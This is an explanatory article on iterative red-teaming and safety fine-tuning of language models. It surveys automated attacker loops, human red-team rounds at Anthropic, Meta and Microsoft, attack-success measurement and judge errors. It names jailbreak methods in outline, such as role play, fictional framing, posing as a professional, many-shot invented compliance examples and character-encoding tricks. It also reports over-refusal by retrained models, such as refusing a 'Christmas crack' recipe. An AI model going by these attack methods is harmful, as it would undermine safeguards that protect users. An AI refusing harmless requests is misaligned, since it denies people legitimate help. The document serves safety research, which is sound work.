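# Iterative red-teaming and safety fine-tuning of language models

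## How a red-team-and-retrain loop works

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to continue any text it is given. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud, but users keep finding wordings that get the help anyway. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for those wordings, so that the developer sees a failure before someone exploits it. The term comes from military exercises, where a red team plays the enemy. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early effort by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs.

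Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Safety fine-tuning reduces harmful outputs by using examples of harmful requests handled well, usually with a refusal or a harmless answer. Some developers alternate red-teaming and safety fine-tuning. They attack the model, retrain it on what they found, then attack the retrained version. The model being made safer is the target model, and one pass of attacking, selecting data and retraining is a round (some papers write "iteration" or "cycle").

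### Why one pass is not enough

One reason is that nobody can list every prompt a user might type. Retraining on a batch of attacks helps against those attacks and similar ones, but an attacker outside the company needs only one prompt that works.

The other reason is that retraining changes the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, including its earlier safety training, so an update that closes one gap can open another. This makes attacks collected against an earlier version a poor guide to the updated model's failures. *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites earlier findings that even a single fine-tuning step can weaken a model's safeguards. The team therefore collects a new set of attacks against every updated model, which also catches weaknesses that its own previous updates introduced. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and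 colleagues, Meta, 2023) gives the same reason for retraining its attacker along with the target.

### One model attacks another

Later work on automated loops usually traces the attacking half to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In it, one language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The question writer and the chatbot were both Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, given different instructions.

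Before Perez and colleagues trained the attacker, it wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. They first fine-tuned it on the questions that had worked, then applied reinforcement learning, with the classifier's verdict on the chatbot's reply as the reward. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it kept repeating one successful theme, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour kept the questions more varied but made them somewhat less successful.

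The automated questions found things people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in an existing dataset of conversations in which people were paid to provoke a chatbot.

Perez and colleagues suggested retraining the chatbot but did not do it. They also raised the idea of training attacker and target jointly, so that the system would repeatedly find failures and fix them. In DeepMind's announcement, they stressed that their method was one component among many. The loops in the following sections are attempts at the joint training they proposed but did not carry out.

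### The steps of a round

Most published schemes fit the following outline.

1. Generate attacks. Human testers, existing attack software or an attacker model (a language model that writes prompts meant to make the target misbehave) produce a batch of prompts.
2. Get the current target's response to each prompt.
3. Judge the responses. A person or, far more often, another model decides which ones are unsafe. Whoever or whatever does this is the judge.
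4. Select data for each side. The attacker's training data are the attacks that worked. The target needs examples of what it should have done, so somebody must turn each failure into a lesson, for example by pairing the attack with a refusal.
5. Update the attacker, the target or both.
6. Test the new target, and decide whether to keep it and whether to go round again.

Step 5 varies most. Human attackers adapt on their own, so a loop that uses them trains only the target. When the attacker is a model, it can train at a different pace from the target. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), each round trains the attacker twice and the target once. Before each of its updates, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours (1,536 in total). The target trains only if the round has produced at least four successful attacks. The judge normally stays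 fixed, though *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) cites a scheme, TriPlay-RL, that trains the judge too. Step 6 can be a formality, or it can determine whether an update is kept. The Safin Team discard any update that fails their tests and end the loop if none passes.

A round is one cycle of red-teaming and retraining, while a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over several turns. Papers use "multi-round" for both repeated retraining and multi-turn conversations. In MART's full name it refers to retraining, and Ge and colleagues left conversational attacks to future work. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, is about conversations. A developer can combine the two, for example by running five rounds of retraining on attacks that each last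 eight turns. In earlier work, Perez and colleagues found that when their attacker held whole dialogues with the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on.

### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. It makes those responses more probable by minimising −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the desired response. When training the target model, x is an attack and y is a refusal or a safe answer. When training an attacker model, y is an attack that worked. SFT is simple and stable, but it requires a source of good responses and does not use examples of the bad answers the model should avoid.

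Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the new model stays close to it. Red-teaming makes these pairs easy to collect, because every successful attack yields a bad response. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the target model trains on pairs that mark a short refusal as better than the harmful answer the attack drew out. A second set of pairs covers harmless requests and marks the original model's helpful answer as better than a refusal.

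Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way to score responses, but no example answers. The model generates responses, the scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An attacker's reward can be as simple as 1 if the judge labels the target's response unsafe and 0 otherwise. RL lets a model discover behaviour that no example showed it, but it also pushes the model towards whatever the scorer rewards, including mistakes. The "invisible" questions show how narrow the result can be. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) surveys earlier schemes that train both the attacker and the target, which have used RL and DPO.

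### Attack success rate and the judge's errors

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that draw an unsafe response; Meta's papers call it the violation rate. ASRs mostly can't be compared across papers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench*, a widely used test of attacks and defences, that changing the maximum length of the target model's response could by itself shift the ASR by up to 30%.

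The number of tries matters even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that scored one response per harmful request for one attack method and 392 for another. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same model can therefore look nearly safe on that request when tested once and nearly defenceless when tested 392 times.

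Then there is the judge. Let α be the true share of unsafe responses, TPR the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the ASR one should expect to measure, with one response per request, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A perfectly safe target (α = 0) still gets a measured failure rate equal to the judge's false-alarm rate. Two targets with the same true failure rate can also get different scores. In one example, both targets fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. The same thing can happen between rounds, because a retrained target is in effect a new system with a new style of answering. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as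 the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 0.24, so a target might look safer after changing only its tone.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, collected 6,642 human labels on responses from models under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, automated judges did little better than chance. On some behaviours the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them did not ensure a correct label. People labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Accuracy over all responses should therefore be a good deal higher. But the researchers did not test models that had been through adversarial training, the kind a retraining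 loop produces.

Sample size also adds uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses the case where failures are rare. Zero failures in 100 attempts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 3%.

### Three yardsticks

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on which attacks the developer runs. Developers commonly use three kinds. A fixed test set keeps the same attack prompts in every round. Fresh attacks are ones that the loop's own attacker generates against the current target. Outside attacks come from a method or source that the loop never trained on.

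In a hypothetical example, a developer's attacker model mostly hides harmful requests inside fictional stories. The fixed test set, written at the same time, also contains many such stories. After one round of red-teaming and retraining, the target model has learned to recognize the hidden requests.

| Invented ASR, 500 attacks per cell | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 40% | 6% |
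| Fresh attacks | 40% | 34% |
| Outside attacks | 30% | 30% |

On the fixed test set, the attack success rate (ASR) has fallen by 85%. But the attacker has also trained, and it now usually poses as a professional with a good reason for asking, which works almost as often as the stories used to. The outside attacks append strings of odd characters found by a search program, and training the model on stories did not make these attacks less successful. The developer could truthfully report an 85% reduction on the fixed test set, a 15% reduction against the retrained attacker, or no reduction against the outside attacks.

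A fixed test set allows a clean comparison between rounds because the questions never change, but it makes a model look safer than it is when the model's training data resemble the test. Mazeika and colleagues criticise a similar problem, in which attack methods are scored on the same metric they optimised. Their benchmark, HarmBench, requires developers to keep its test behaviours out of tuning.

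Results on newly generated attacks are harder to interpret because the attacker and the target both change between rounds. A flat violation rate could mean that the target learned nothing or that it improved as fast as the attacker. Violation rates on fixed and new prompts can also move in opposite directions. Between the first and second rounds of MART, the rate on a fixed set fell from 15.4% to 10.1%, while the rate on newly generated attacks rose from 29.7% to 31.9%. In *CHASE* (2026), the target grew steadily more resistant to five attacks held out of training, even as the loop's own attacker succeeded more often and the quality of its attacks declined.

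Outside attacks come closest to what a stranger would try, so they deserve the most weight in judging whether a model is safer in use. They are still only a sample of what strangers might try, and once a developer trains on one, it no longer counts as an outside attack.

### Over-refusal

A target that refused every request would score 0% on all three measures but would be useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and answering them is called benign compliance. The loop can easily cause over-refusal because, if most of the training examples pair an alarming-looking prompt with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse whatever looks alarming, including a novelist's question about poisons.

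Developers therefore mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, as with the flipped DPO pairs above, and measure benign compliance alongside the ASR. If a rule lets each update lose two percentage points of benign compliance relative to the previous model, the model can lose ten points over five rounds without any update breaking the rule. The Safin Team prevent this by comparing every candidate with the model they started from.

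## Early loops with human attackers

Before researchers trained language models to act as attackers, they paid people to do it. An early target was a filter, not a chatbot.

### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tried to make a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe harder to fool. They started with one trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. They defined "offensive" as anything one would not send in a friendly conversation with someone one had just met online. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's label after every try.

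Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks. Dinan and colleagues trained the next classifier on the Wikipedia comments plus the attacks from every round so far, and added nine harmless chat messages for each attack. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the newest one.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Profanity appeared in 18% of the messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat, but in only 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. Attackers relied more on negation, figurative language and remarks that offend only people with the right background knowledge.

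The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines recall (the share of offensive messages it catches) and precision (the share of messages it flags that are offensive). A perfect score is 100. The last column is for a control trained on 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier.

| F1 on | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Control |
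|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | – | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | – | – | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | – | 32.1 | – | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

A dash marks a score that had to be zero, because workers could submit only messages that this classifier had already passed. The classifier from the first round scored 71.8 on new examples of first-round attacks but only 32.1 on attacks from the third round, so one round gave little protection against later attacks. Later classifiers mostly kept their earlier gains, probably because each trained on all the previous attacks. The control had just as many new offensive examples but did badly on later attacks, so the kind of example mattered more than the number.

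The final classifier still caught only half of the third-round attacks. Each round's test set held just 100 attacks, so differences of a point or two mean little. Precision on the Wikipedia comments fell from 85% for the original classifier to 71% after three rounds, against 82% for the control. A larger share of the comments the hardened classifier flagged were therefore false alarms, a problem similar to over-refusal in a language model.

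Dinan and colleagues then changed the format, showing workers part of a conversation and asking for an offensive reply that the classifier would pass. The average score rose again to 2.89, even though workers now faced the classifier from the third round. About 77% of their messages got past both classifiers, compared with 18% in the third round. A reply can be innocent by itself but insulting as an answer to the previous message, and the classifier had never been trained on conversations. Retraining on 3,000 of these attacks helped, especially when the new classifier received the conversation as input (F1 of 66.4, against 59.0 without it).

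### Twenty rounds of a reading task

Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, on a task unrelated to safety. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a given statement definitely follows from it. They used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly and a few weeks of work would resemble a much longer effort on a larger scale.

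They ran three versions side by side, with different workers in each:

- In the ordinary version, workers wrote statements without seeing any model.
- In the static version, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the dynamic version, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything this group had written so far.

For each version, workers wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total, and about 7,000 of these passed a check by other workers. In the static and dynamic versions, workers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and passed the check.

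Wallace and colleagues, along with other specialists, wrote 979 test statements for the final comparison, none of them designed to fool a particular model. The ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on the dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the ordinary data, which implies that the latter's accuracy was about 79%. The static data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

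The workers' success rate against the static model stayed roughly level, while their success rate against the dynamic model fell over the rounds. Sentences in the dynamic version also grew more complex from round to round, but those in the other two versions did not. In round 20, for a passage about Michael Faraday's family, one worker in the ordinary version wrote a statement giving the name of Faraday's mother. A worker in the dynamic version fooled the model with a statement about how many uncles and aunts Faraday had, which requires some counting.

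Wallace and colleagues think varied, difficult examples help only when there are enough of them, because a small set is hard to learn from. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but they considered the adversarial examples better value. The dynamic data also helped a newer model that had not been used to collect it, though the advantage over the static data shrank to about one percentage point. They stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on held-out data was levelling off.

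This is good evidence that updating the target between rounds can produce better training data than attacking a frozen one, since the static version controls for the effect of adversarial writing alone. It is much weaker evidence about safety tuning. Other workers can check whether a statement follows from a passage, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The model also had no way to do well by refusing, so the experiment could not measure over-refusal. The specialists' test measured average accuracy, not the worst case.

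The gains were also narrow. On two outside test sets with other passages, all three models did about as well as the model they started from. This matters for chatbots, whose users will not stick to ten topics.

### Anthropic's weekly retraining

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they picked the more helpful reply. In red-teaming conversations they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic then trained a separate preference model on these choices and used its score as the reward for the assistant.

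The preference model becomes less reliable as the assistant improves, because its training data contains few replies of such high quality. So Bai and colleagues had the workers compare replies from the newest assistants, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new assistant. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, so the team kept several versions in use at once for variety.

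The project collected human feedback in repeated rounds, but 42,000 of its roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the earliest assistant, before any RLHF. The weekly phase collected 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none from red-teaming. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether repeated attacks make a model safer.

A controlled test by Bai and colleagues suggests that fresh feedback makes an assistant more helpful. They trained two assistants on equal amounts of helpfulness data with the same settings. One learned only from comparisons collected with the earliest assistant. The other learned from equal parts of those comparisons, comparisons from the weekly retraining phase, and comparisons from an intermediate system that generated several replies and kept the ones the preference model scored highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. But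 the test cannot separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of the intermediate data, and Bai and colleagues caution that their workers had probably become better at the task over time.

Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to the red-teaming instruction to pick the more harmful reply. The instruction let workers explore how badly a conversation could go, but the resulting data rarely contained a thoughtful answer to a harmful request after the first turn. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have workers mostly choose the better reply.

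### The 38,961 attacks

Anthropic described the attacks themselves in its separate red-teaming paper. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a model to say something harmful. They attacked models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it behave like a chatbot
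- the same model with 14 example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a system that generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a preference model rated least harmful, a method called rejection sampling
- a model trained with RLHF on the preference model's score

The project had a single attack-and-retrain cycle. Anthropic trained a preference model on the 17,739 attacks on the largest model with example conversations, then used it to build the rejection-sampling and RLHF versions. Workers attacked those versions too.

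The best-known finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no clear trend with size. The RLHF trend appears when the preference model scores the replies, but not when the attackers rate their own success, and RLHF had explicitly trained the models to raise the preference model's score. The attackers' ratings were also noisy. When three other workers reviewed a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement on how well the attacks had succeeded was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The size trend may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the best-known result suggests.

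Rejection sampling made models hardest to attack overall, apparently in part because the replies were evasive. The 14 example conversations made no discernible difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same technique had reduced toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts in their earlier work. They suspected the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people in live conversation.

Even a large group of attackers left gaps in coverage. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few workers used templates to write many similar ones, which payment per task encouraged. Nobody in the dataset tried to get harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff found that asking the RLHF model to play a malicious character worked, but the released data contained no attacks of this type. The researchers also doubted that workers could judge answers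 on subjects such as weapons or chemistry.

The process was also expensive. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers alone and estimated the full cost, including engineering and computing, at ten times that or more. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF research, describes repeated rounds of human feedback as effective but expensive and slow. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) judged that most open-source groups could not collect fresh human feedback, and used preference models trained on existing public data as a substitute. Meta still used human attackers for Llama 2, the chat model it released in 2023.

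## Human-led loops in the Llama and Phi releases

Llama 2-Chat is the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta built in several sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta offered the models for download and could not retrain downloaded copies, so most of the safety work had to come before release. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two loops that relied on people. Annotators compared answers from the newest models every week, and red teams attacked each new version when it was released internally.

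### Fourteen weekly batches

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Annotators working on safety wrote prompts they expected to draw an unsafe answer, then picked the safer one. Meta told them to vary both the topic (crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, unqualified medical or legal advice) and the technique, such as role play, false premises or misspelling. Anthropic's red-teamers had instead picked the more harmful answer, which left Bai and colleagues short of good answers to harmful requests.

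The first of the 14 batches contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. The total, for helpfulness and safety together, was about 1.4 million. Of the safety comparisons, 18% paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, 47% had two safe answers, and 35% had two unsafe answers. Meta discarded any comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Meta used these choices to train two reward models, one that scores answers for safety and one for helpfulness. (Ge and colleagues later reused both in MART.) It then used the reward models to train five successive versions of the assistant, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each round of tuning, Meta collected new comparisons of the latest version's answers to keep the reward models reliable, as Bai and colleagues had done.

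As the assistant improved, annotators found it harder to choose between answers, and the share of comparisons they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the batches. The third version, which Meta had trained only on answers from the second, struggled more than its predecessors to write rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and says this fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. The next week's annotators also saw answers from both the new model and the previous one, so Meta could check for lost abilities at no extra cost.

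### Three stages of safety tuning

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Trained annotators wrote attacks and the answers the model should have given. Meta instructed them in its guidelines to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks of the request, and finally offer further information if possible. After a few thousand examples, the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, and Meta stopped collecting examples.

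The second stage was safety RLHF, which used the weekly comparisons. Meta mostly used a simple form of RLHF in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward models picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Anthropic had used the same selection step to choose what workers saw, but Meta also trained on the selected answers. For the last version, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

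The reward for PPO had to combine two scores that can conflict. A clear explanation of how to run a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. If S is the safety score of an answer and H its helpfulness score, Meta's rule was:

- reward = S, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if S was below 0.15
- reward = H, otherwise

Safety therefore took priority if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below that cutoff were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe answers. If Meta had not tagged the prompt, nearly half of the unsafe answers would have been rewarded for helpfulness.

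The third stage was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an attack, and the model gave a safer answer. Meta then removed the sentence and trained the model to give that answer to the attack alone. Some of the added instructions also contained a template for the type of risk, such as refuting a false claim before anything else. These tailored instructions raised safety scores more than the general one.

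Context distillation could also make answers worse. One prompt asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. The model's ordinary answer traced the symbol to a 19th-century cartoon by Thomas Nast, but the distilled answer was a vague lecture on stereotypes. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts, and kept the distilled answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the ordinary one.

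### What more safety data did

Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affects the model. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six models with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The two reward models then scored each model's answers. The average safety score rose markedly with more safety data, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

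By that measure the extra safety data did no harm, but when Meta's researchers used the models, they noticed a change that the reward scores did not reflect. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted how often each model refused legitimate requests. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, refusals stayed below 0.1% even with all the safety data. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but are harmless, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% as the share of safety data increased. One model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it interpreted "crack" as the drug.

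The average helpfulness score didn't reflect this because few ordinary prompts look dangerous. A nurse or a crime writer would run into the problem far more often than the average user.

Meta had already collected all the data and varied only how much of it each of the six models received, so the experiment measures the effect of data volume rather than of repeated attacks. Dinan and colleagues had found that the kind of example mattered more than the number, which Meta's experiment could not test.

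### Violating prompts per person per hour

More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Some were specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law and creative writing. Meta also recruited people from a range of social and ethnic backgrounds. Each participant received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then joined a subteam focused on one type of risk or attack. After every conversation, participants recorded the type of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale. They judged only English answers, though some of their prompts were in other languages.

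After each exercise, Meta analysed the conversations and used some of them to fine-tune the model and train the reward models. The red-teamers noted that early versions supplied harmful content without comment, while slightly later versions remarked that the content was inappropriate but still supplied it. According to Meta, the latest versions no longer did this. An automated judge that looked only for disapproving phrases would have scored the middle versions as safe.

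Meta ran further rounds over several months and measured each new version by the red team's output:

γ = violating prompts found ÷ (people × hours worked)

A violating prompt is one that draws an answer that breaks Meta's safety rules. Meta measures a model's robustness with γ, the average number of violating prompts a red-teamer finds per hour, so a lower value means a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The average time a red-teamer needed to find a violating prompt rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

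γ is useful because it accounts for the attacker's effort. People adapt to each version, so γ measures success with new attacks, and a developer can't lower it just by training on a fixed list of prompts. It also gives a rough estimate of exposure. At γ = 0.45, 350 people working for one hour would still find about 157 violating prompts, and a popular model has far more users than that.

But γ depends on the people as well as the model. If the red-teamers became more skilled, the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 understates the model's improvement. If they moved on to longer conversations, they would have tried fewer attacks per hour, and γ could have fallen without any change in the model. Wallace and colleagues used a frozen model to control for such effects, but Meta reports no similar control. Meta also gives only the first and last values, and only for the 7-billion-parameter model, which it offers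 as an example. It is therefore unclear whether most of the gain came in the first round or whether γ was still falling at the end. Meta expected more red-teaming to bring further gains.

Meta also retested prompts that had succeeded in the previous exercise, and on average each new version resisted 90% of them. This result is weaker than it may seem, because Meta had used data from those exercises in training, so the model may have seen many of the same prompts.

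### Borderline prompts and automated attacks in Llama 3

Meta gave the borderline prompts a larger role in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two sets of human-written prompts. Adversarial prompts are meant to elicit a harmful answer, and borderline prompts resemble them but have a safe and helpful answer. Meta used prompts of both types for training and testing. It mainly measured the violation rate and the false refusal rate, its term for over-refusal. Its internal tests contain more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

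Meta mixed adversarial and borderline examples into both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the areas it found hardest. The right mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and larger models were better at telling borderline prompts from harmful ones. Meta also concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Human-written data could be prone to errors and inconsistencies, especially where the safety rules were subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check it.

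Meta now also generated attacks automatically. It used programs to modify existing attack prompts, and it used Rainbow Teaming to search for attacks that differ from one another in several ways, such as subject and style. The red team, made up of specialists in security, machine learning and particular regional markets, used an attacker model for some of its multi-turn conversations.

Some discoveries led to specific fixes. Filling a long prompt with invented examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests makes the real chatbot more likely to comply. Meta trained Llama 3 on such prompts paired with safe answers. Meta reports that this largely removed the effect of the extra length, even with 256 invented examples, and had little effect on false refusals. Several other attacks kept working across successive versions of the model, particularly in combination.

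Meta gives less detail about the rounds of red-teaming than it did for Llama 2. It describes the red-teaming as recurring but does not say how many exercises there were or how far each one reduced the violation rate. The red team's findings went into the training data and the internal tests. This keeps the tests up to date, but it makes results for successive versions hard to compare and tends to make the model look safer than it is.

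Part of the safety that Meta reports for Llama 3 comes from a separate model, Llama Guard 3, which checks users' prompts and the assistant's answers. On English prompts, it cut violations by 86% compared with Llama 3 alone but roughly doubled false refusals. Developers who download Llama 3 can choose whether to use it.

### Muse Spark

Meta's newer Muse models power its own assistant, Meta AI, which Meta runs itself and can still change after release. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, describes an outside red team that found a handful of successful attacks on the first model, Muse Spark. Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. These fixes may have been new filters or monitoring rules, which don't change the model, so they did not necessarily involve retraining.

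Meta compared Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests. An attacker model that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.0%, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for the others. But it also refused the largest share of harmless cybersecurity requests, at 11.0%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 (10.5%) and well above the other two.

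Meta judged that Muse Spark, without safeguards, might pose a high risk of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model after adding protections that included refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. In June it released a variant, for which Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judges the same protections adequate. Retraining is only one part of this arrangement, so its contribution is harder for outsiders to measure.

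### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft released the Phi-3 models in April 2024. They have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe their safety tuning in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* and call the method a "break-fix" cycle. It had five steps:

1. Collect safety data from public datasets and from the red team's findings.
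2. Train the model on these data, mixed with ordinary training data, through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
3. Run automated tests of safety and general quality, and choose the best versions.
4. Give those versions to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the people training the model.
5. Identify the remaining weaknesses and use them to plan the next round of data.

The public data included Anthropic's human comparisons, and Microsoft had GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers. Within each cycle, the developers could repeat the second and third steps, testing several versions trained on different data before the red team saw any of them. This saved the red team's time for versions that had passed the tests that took less effort.

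The red team considered two types of attacker. A low-skilled attacker asks directly for harmful content, and an intermediate one uses well-known tricks such as disguising the text with a simple code. The team tested each type with single prompts and with conversations of five or eight turns. In the conversations, GPT-4 played the low-skilled attacker and people played the intermediate one. Team members checked the automated scores and corrected any errors. No test used a skilled attacker with a search program.

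Microsoft says it repeated the cycle "multiple times" but gives no exact number. On prompts that the red team had used, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds than before. The baseline was a model without safety tuning, so the figure combines the benefit of ordinary safety tuning with any benefit from repeating it. Haider and colleagues say the repeated cycle fixed many more problems than a single round of training typically can. That may well be true, but they report no comparison with a model that went through just one round on the same amount of data.

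Another of Microsoft's tests suggests a smaller gain. GPT-4 held conversations with each model and tried to get it to break its safety rules, and Microsoft counted every response with even mild harm as a failure. The Phi-3 models failed in 10.7% to 12.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, the previous model. This comparison is also imperfect because Phi-2 is a different model, not Phi-3 before safety training.

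Microsoft measured over-refusal with XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The results table includes Google's open model Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (higher is better) | Harmless prompts refused (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
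| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Haider and colleagues present this as a trade-off and write that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium. This understates Llama 3's lead over their own model, since Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts and about a fifth as many of the harmless ones. The comparison fits Meta's claim that borderline examples help a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it can't prove the claim because the models differ in many other ways.

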